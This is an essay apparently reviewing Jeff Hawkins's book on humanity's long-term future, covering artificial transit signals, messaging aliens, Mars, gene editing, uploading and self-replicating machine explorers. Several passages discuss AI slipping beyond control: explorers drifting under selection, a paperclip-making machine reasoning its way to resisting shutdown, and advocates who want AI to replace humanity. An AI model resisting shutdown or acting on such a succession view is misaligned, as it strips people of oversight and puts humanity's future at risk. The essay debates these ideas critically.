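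The objects would have to be enormous. The share of a star's light that a round object blocks is the square of the ratio of its radius to the star's. Earth's radius is about 1/109 of the Sun's, so Earth blocks only about 0.008 percent of the Sun's light. In *On artificial transits feasibility and SETI* (2005), Arnold calculated that an iron disc almost as wide as Earth and a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh about a billion tonnes, roughly as much as all the steel the world made in 2004. Melting the iron would take only about three days of the world's energy consumption at the time. But the largest screen Arnold could find that anyone had opened in space was 20 metres across.

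Few observers would also see a single disc cross the Sun, because they would have to be close to the plane of its orbit. For an orbit the size of Earth's, the crossing would be visible from about 0.5 percent of all directions. Arnold estimates that this range still includes between 25,000 and 75,000 stars within about 1,000 light years. Lacki calculates that covering every direction would take about 340 objects on different orbits. If each orbit carried Arnold's eleven-disc pattern, that would require 3,740 discs, or nearly four thousand years of steel production at the 2004 rate. Smaller orbits would reduce the number of discs, and builders might get the iron from asteroids.

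Keeping the pattern intact is even harder. Arnold warns that a formation might need motors to hold its spacing, unless its members sit at two stable points along a planet's orbit. Sunlight would also push on such thin discs. Arnold would use that pressure to steer them into place, but it would keep pushing them after nobody was left to steer.

A large swarm would eventually destroy itself. To cover the whole sky, its objects need orbits tilted at many different angles. Builders could nest these orbits so that none crossed at first, but the planets' gravity would gradually shift them until some did and objects began to collide. Fragments from each collision would break other objects, a process Lacki also examines in *Ground to Dust* (2025). For Sun-blockers at Earth's distance, he estimates that a typical object would be hit after about a million years, and says the destruction could go much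 faster. A million years is within the range of lifetimes Hawkins mentions, but it greatly weakens the case for the signal. If 10,000 civilisations each left a signal that lasted a million years, only one would be running at a time, not 1,000. Some orbits shared with Venus may be stable for 100 million years, according to Arnold, but the signal from a few objects there would reach only part of the sky.

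Hawkins writes that "We already possess the means" to build the system. Richard Dawkins admired the idea enough to end his foreword to the book with it, but he wrote there that "It's beyond us today." Dawkins is right, and Arnold took the same view in 2005 and 2013. Hawkins says that if people can't build a signal, they should assume that other civilisations can't either and look for a different method, so by his own rule he should look for an alternative to this one.

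### Would it be safe to send?

METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) means deliberately signalling to other civilisations. Its critics fear that more advanced beings would find Earth and kill, enslave or accidentally infect humans. Hawkins compares these critics to new entrepreneurs who keep an idea secret in case someone steals it. He thinks such entrepreneurs would do better to tell everyone and get advice. But a company can survive the theft of an idea, whereas humanity might not survive an attack, and advice from another civilisation could take thousands of years to arrive.

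His main argument is that the fear depends on several improbable assumptions. The aliens must be able to travel between stars and be willing to spend the time and energy. They must need something from Earth that they can't get more easily elsewhere. Despite their technology, they must be unable to detect life on Earth unless people announce themselves. They must also be willing to do harm, which Hawkins thinks is unlikely. He reasons that any species that survived long enough to cross the galaxy must have overcome the dangers he sees in human nature, and would probably no longer be driven by aggression or false beliefs.

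The point about detection is a good one, since Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for far longer than people have existed. It is less reassuring about a civilisation that ignores microbes but worries about rivals, which could have a reason to attack even if it needed nothing from Earth. A species might also have learned to keep peace at home while remaining hostile to strangers.

Chace objects that nobody can predict what aliens would do, and he accuses Hawkins of being complacent about them, as about AI. Hawkins gives no probabilities for his five assumptions. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 3 percent chance that all five were true. He may believe the true figure is far lower, but the number of assumptions alone isn't enough to show that there is "nothing to fear."

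Chace also asks why astronomers haven't seen a signal of this kind from another civilisation. He suggests that perhaps telescopes aren't good enough yet, or perhaps nobody is out there. NASA's Kepler telescope has already made a partial search. *Technosignatures in Transit* (2019) calls it a nearly perfect instrument for finding artificial structures, although it was built to find planets. Kepler watched only about 100,000 of the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars. If 1,000 signals were running, there would be one for every 100 million stars, and Kepler would almost certainly have missed them all. Its failure to find one would be more significant if ten million civilisations had each left a signal lasting a billion years, because it should then have seen about one, provided the signals were visible from every direction.

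Hawkins calls METI the most important thing people can do to discover intelligent life, because they must work out how to send a lasting signal before they know what to look for. This is a reason to design a signal but not to build one, since astronomers can search for Arnold's patterns without putting anything in front of the Sun. They would get the benefit Hawkins describes while avoiding the risk that worries Chace.

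### What the living would get from it

Hawkins expects people to object that the money would do more good improving life on Earth. He answers that every government, business and household has to balance urgent problems against long-term ones, and that "not investing in the long term guarantees future failure." This is a better argument for preventing extinction than for preserving a record of humanity, since the record's intended recipients would benefit only if prevention failed.

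He therefore adds three benefits that would come sooner. The project would keep people aware of the threats they face, lead more of them to think about the long-term consequences of human actions, and give life a kind of purpose even if the species eventually fails. He offers no evidence for the first two, though writing a will does make people think about their own death. The third depends on how much someone cares about being remembered. Even modest benefits might justify the cost of an archive that fits in a hand and shares a lander with other cargo. A swarm of planet-sized discs would require far more resources from living people, who could get most of the same benefits just by planning it.

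## Should intelligent machines carry human knowledge into space?

An archive in orbit can't repair or copy itself, so it will eventually become unreadable. In Chapter 16, Hawkins proposes intelligent machines that could look after human knowledge and add to it. He reaches this idea by asking what people are trying to save when they struggle to avoid extinction. Until now, he says, living has meant preserving genes, whether people realised it or not. He thinks people could choose to preserve knowledge instead.

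### Genes or knowledge

Hawkins calls genes "just molecules that replicate." A gene that copies itself well in one environment may do badly in another, so evolution has no overall direction, and he sees no reason to call a tree better than a virus. He argues that knowledge does have a direction. Nobody could explain why things fell until Newton produced a theory of gravity. Einstein's theory kept what Newton's got right and described unusual conditions better, and Hawkins says people will never go back. Knowledge also has end goals, because questions have answers. Early explorers didn't know whether the Earth went on forever, but now anyone can look up its size.

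The gravity example shows knowledge improving while people keep testing it. But people can also lose what they knew, and Hawkins worries about "another dark age." A steady direction also doesn't make something valuable, since a disease can progress steadily too. Earlier in the chapter, he writes that the universe doesn't care what people choose, and that "The only desirable future is the one that we desire." If so, he can only invite others to share his preference for knowledge over genes, not show that knowledge is worthier. He seems content with that, since he says he isn't prescribing what people should do.

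Many people would choose neither. Joel Deerwester, who posted notes on the book in 2024, recoiled from the sentence about the two futures and wrote that he loves his wife and kids. Evolution may explain why parents love their children, but parents don't love them as a way of spreading molecules, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to continue may simply want there to be people.

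### Mars and edited genes

Hawkins considers two ways of keeping people alive before he turns to machines. One is to settle Mars, which would probably escape an asteroid strike or nuclear war on Earth. He admits that Mars is a terrible place to live, because the soil is poisonous, the Sun's radiation is dangerous, and a broken window could kill a whole family. He would therefore send intelligent robots to build airtight habitats, extract water and make air before many people arrived. The solar-powered robots would work mostly without instructions, because waiting for messages from Earth would slow them down.

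Settlers on Mars would still have old brains and false beliefs. Hawkins imagines ten million people living there two hundred years from now, when Earth's climate starts to fail and billions more want to join them. A second planet helps most when the two don't face the same disasters or spread them to each other. Suppose each planet had a 10 percent chance of destroying itself in a given century. If the disasters were independent, the chance of losing both planets would be 1 percent. If a disaster on either planet had an even chance of bringing down the other, that chance would rise to 10 percent, no better than with one planet, because the trouble could start in two places. Hawkins still supports settling Mars, but his theory of human nature suggests that the two planets would share many dangers.

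The other way is to change human genes. Hawkins imagines edits that would let people live in low gravity, make them less aggressive, or let them survive freezing, as some fish do, and sleep through a journey of thousands of years. Making people less aggressive is the only proposal in the chapter that would address the cause of the danger. It would not correct false beliefs, though, and a gentle person can still do terrible harm out of a mistaken sense of duty. Hawkins doubts that anyone yet knows enough about DNA to say whether such changes are possible.

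Hawkins insists that nobody should be forced to edit their genes. But parents would be choosing for children who couldn't consent, and he suggests that people already on Mars might require newcomers to have the edit. He also says that people who reject gene editing on principle have chosen a future that serves existing genes or viral false beliefs. This is unfair to anyone whose principle is that parents shouldn't run irreversible experiments on their children.

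### Why not upload a brain or merge it with a machine?

Chapter 14 discusses two other ways to escape biology, and Hawkins summarised his objections on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One is uploading, which would mean copying a brain into a computer. He said that nobody has even a remote idea how to do it, that it would require replicating the whole body as well as the brain, and that it won't happen within a hundred years.

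Hawkins also thinks people would dislike the result of copying their brains. If a computer copied Fridman's brain today, the copy would feel that it was Fridman, but the original would still be sitting in his chair and wouldn't agree to be disposed of. People tend to imagine being copied on their deathbed, when the original dies straight away, which only makes it harder to notice that there were two people and one of them died. Hawkins compares the copy to his daughters, who are somewhat like him but whose experiences he doesn't share.

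The argument works well against copying but is less convincing against a gradual method, in which surgeons replace neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. The patient would stay awake throughout, and there would never be a second person to compare with the first. Given his concerns, Hawkins could raise a better objection, which is that a faithful upload would include the old brain and so preserve the fears and rivalries he wants to leave behind.

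Merging means connecting a living brain to a computer, as the company Neuralink hopes to do. Hawkins accepts that a patient can learn to control an artificial arm with a few hundred signals. Sharing thoughts would involve billions, and the computer would need to identify what type of cell it was reading and what that cell was doing. Fridman thought that surgery would be the harder problem and that machine learning could decode a clean signal. Hawkins replied that someone would conclude this from today's machine learning, but not from studying the brain.

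Hawkins thinks even a successful merger would achieve little, because the person would still be a biological organism and would still die. Fridman objected that smarter individuals can share what they learn, so everyone might benefit, as they did from the internet. Hawkins answered that a separate machine could be just as smart without "this biological nonsense", and that he could simply talk to it. This is a good answer if the goal is to preserve knowledge after extinction, but it matters less to someone who wants to think better during their own life.

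### Machines as children

Hawkins therefore prefers machines that share human knowledge but not human genes. They would preserve knowledge as people do now, by continually passing copies to others, so that no single loss would destroy it. They would also add to it. He expects them to have more memory than people, think faster, have new kinds of senses, and be better scientists.

Hawkins asked Fridman whether he should send his children around the universe, or an intelligent machine that was "like a child that represents me." Children outlive their parents, carry some of what their parents taught them and learn things of their own. When Fridman suggested that such a machine might be just a database with a very good model of the world, Hawkins said no, it would be conscious. He also uses the comparison to argue against uploading. The two uses are consistent, because a child can be an heir without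 satisfying a parent's wish to go on living.

Distance is the main reason to send machines. The Voyager 1 probe travels at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed, a trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would take about 77,000 years. Hawkins mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push tiny spacecraft there with lasers and receive pictures within several decades. Craft that small would have trouble carrying anything that could build or repair a machine. Even after explorers reached Alpha Centauri, anyone on Earth who radioed them a question would wait almost nine years for the answer.

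### The ban on self-replication

Machines sent to explore space would eventually wear out. If a tenth of them failed on each journey between stars, about 350 of every 1,000 would remain after ten journeys and probably none after a hundred. Hawkins accepts that they must be able to repair themselves and, when necessary, make copies. Yet according to a transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he told Fridman "don't ever, ever create a self-replicating system." In one of his talks, according to an account by the engineering company Siemens, he said that intelligent machines won't be able to self-replicate, but closed by saying that people should build them to spread human knowledge around the universe.

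Hawkins acknowledges the conflict in Chapter 16, where he writes that most intelligent machines won't be able to copy themselves, but that for these explorers "it is a requirement." He points out that machines that run on silicon chips would have to build chip factories, and everything that supplies them, on a barren planet. He thinks this may be the main reason the plan could fail. He suggests that engineers might solve the problem by learning to make machines that replicate using common elements, as living things do, but such machines are the kind of thing he fears most.

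Distance would protect people on Earth to some extent, but it wouldn't stop the machines from evolving. Crossing the Milky Way in steps as long as the trip to Alpha Centauri would take about 23,000 journeys. If the explorers built successors at each stop, they would go through roughly twice as many generations as *Homo sapiens* has had so far. A machine that drifted towards making more copies would leave more descendants than one that spent its time studying its surroundings. According to Hawkins, this is how animals came to have their drives. He calls this part of the chapter "Leaving Darwin's Orbit", but after enough copying, natural selection might shape the explorers too.

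Designers could try to prevent this by making every machine check its copies against the original and destroy any that differ. Computers can copy a file far more exactly than cells copy DNA. But the machines would have to learn, and to adapt their bodies to materials that nobody had foreseen. So the designers would need to let them change almost everything about themselves except their purpose, and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

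A more modest plan would avoid much of the problem. Factories under human control could build explorers that repair themselves but never reproduce, and send several to each of the nearest stars. The explorers could pass new knowledge to one another by radio, because copying knowledge doesn't require building another machine. They would eventually wear out and would never fill the galaxy, but they would still protect human knowledge against a disaster in the solar system, as long as they could be built to survive the journey.

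The plan to fill the galaxy also undermines Hawkins's argument that an alien species able to cross the galaxy has probably outgrown aggression. He believes biological creatures can't make the trip, so any visitors would probably be machines that copy themselves. He imagines his own explorers reaching a planet with only single-celled life, much like Earth a few billion years ago, and needing to replace two of their members. If machines like these had reached the early Earth and built copies from its common elements, people might never have existed.

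### What would make them explore?

Hawkins says that "Curiosity is one of our old-brain functions," and that people explore because exploring helped their genes to spread. The machines sent to explore space would have no old brain, so somebody would have to give them curiosity. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hawkins describes a future driven by "intelligence and the desire to understand the world," but on his theory intelligence is like a map and does not itself include that desire.

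In Hawkins's account of learning, the neocortex pays attention when its predictions fail. Designers could similarly build a machine that looks for places where its predictions are poor and tries to improve them. A machine designed only to seek surprise could watch random static indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable. Designers would also have to make the machine protect itself. Richard Dawkins, summarising Hawkins's view of machines in the foreword, asks why one without an old brain would want to survive. Indifference to survival is reassuring in a machine that people may need to switch off, but an explorer with no drive to survive would have no reason to repair itself.

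Curiosity might also arise without anyone adding it. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make better paperclip machines. Hawkins can't comfortably rely on this argument, because the same reasoning leads people to expect a machine to resist being switched off, and he rejects that conclusion. A machine that valued physics only as a tool might also stop studying it once it knew enough, and would have no use for the history of the dinosaurs.

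Either way, the explorers would need a goal that lasted tens of thousands of years and would have to pursue it without supervision. Hawkins's main assurances about machines are that they will accept new instructions and that people can stop them. Neither assurance offers much protection when an instruction takes more than four years to arrive and there may be nobody left to send it.

### Insurance or replacement?

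Fridman asked Hawkins whether he would be okay with the human species vanishing if intelligent systems preserved its knowledge and kept expanding it. Hawkins answered, "I want our knowledge to be preserved and expanded." He added, "Am I okay with humans dying? No, I don't want that to happen." He imagined that he and Fridman were the last two people on Earth, and said he would feel better knowing that machines carrying human knowledge had already left.

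This is a wish for insurance, and Hawkins used the phrase "insurance policy" later in the conversation. It doesn't imply that he wants humanity to die out. Just before Fridman's question, he had said it wouldn't be terrible if humanity's ultimate outcome was to create intelligent offspring quite unlike itself, but he described people staying on Earth for as long as they could. In Chapter 16 he writes that nobody has to choose between the two futures, because "It is possible to do both."

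Other people do want machines to take over. In 2024 Hawkins was a guest on The Trajectory, a podcast hosted by the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, in an episode titled *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The episode is part of a series about a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. Hawkins gives his explorers a much smaller role in the book, where they carry knowledge to other stars and leave people to run their own planet.

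Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports Faggella's view that creating such a successor should be the purpose of AI. It also recounts an argument at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party where, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, the Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that the people who believe AI should replace humanity are few but hold positions of great influence.

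In her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose them. The article opens at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could remain "just a tool for us." Hawkins would agree with Carson about most machines. His space explorers are harder to classify, because they would no longer be tools if they outlived everyone who could use them.

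Critics of succession have more reason to worry about Hawkins's values than about his plan. He assumes that the species is important because of its intelligence, not its particular genes. If that were the whole reason, machines that were better scientists would be more important than people, and a government with limited resources should favour them. Human extinction would then be a very small loss once the machines knew everything people knew. Hawkins plainly doesn't accept this, so he must think that human lives matter for some other reason too. Preserving human knowledge as an insurance policy doesn't depend on ranking knowledge above people, because someone who cares about people more than anything else could still want a record of them to survive.

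### Would knowledge be the right thing to save?

Fridman would send "the extremes of conscious experiences," above all love, rather than Wikipedia. He said in his introduction to the interview that aliens would surely already have physics, mathematics and computers. He would record experiences of suffering, hate and happiness directly from human brains, in enough detail for aliens to replay them.

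In Hawkins's account of knowledge, the universe follows one set of laws and science moves towards them. If so, scientists of other species should eventually arrive at the same physics. He also suspects that technological species have arisen many times. Human science might save another species centuries of work, but it would be the part of the archive that others could most easily replace. Nobody else could work out what it was like to live in Havana in 1950, or why people laughed at a particular joke. Hawkins wants the machines to carry human history as well as science, and on this argument the history may be more valuable.

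Fridman's version has problems too. Recording experience in that much detail would be at least as hard as the merger Hawkins considers remote, and an alien might have nothing like the brain needed to replay it. If nobody could feel a recording of love, it would only be more data. Conscious heirs would continue experience better than a recording, and Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious and clearly distinct individuals. But Hawkins traces affection to the old brain, which he wants to leave out, so his machines might know every fact about love and still not love anyone.

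The love of knowledge raises a similar difficulty. If curiosity comes from the old brain, Hawkins is siding with one inherited drive against others, rather than with the new brain against the old. His pleasure in understanding the universe would then have the same kind of origin as other people's pleasure in their children.

Hawkins's best reply is that a desire's origin doesn't determine its worth. Curiosity may have evolved because it helped animals find food, but people now use it to study galaxies they will never reach, just as couples who use contraception enjoy sex without having children. People can also examine their drives and decide which ones to encourage. Curiosity does well under examination because it helps people examine themselves, whereas greed and the wish to dominate often depend on people not looking closely at the harm they cause. He can therefore value knowledge while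 accepting that the desire for it evolved. But affection can pass the same examination, since people who think carefully about why they love their families may go on loving them just as much.
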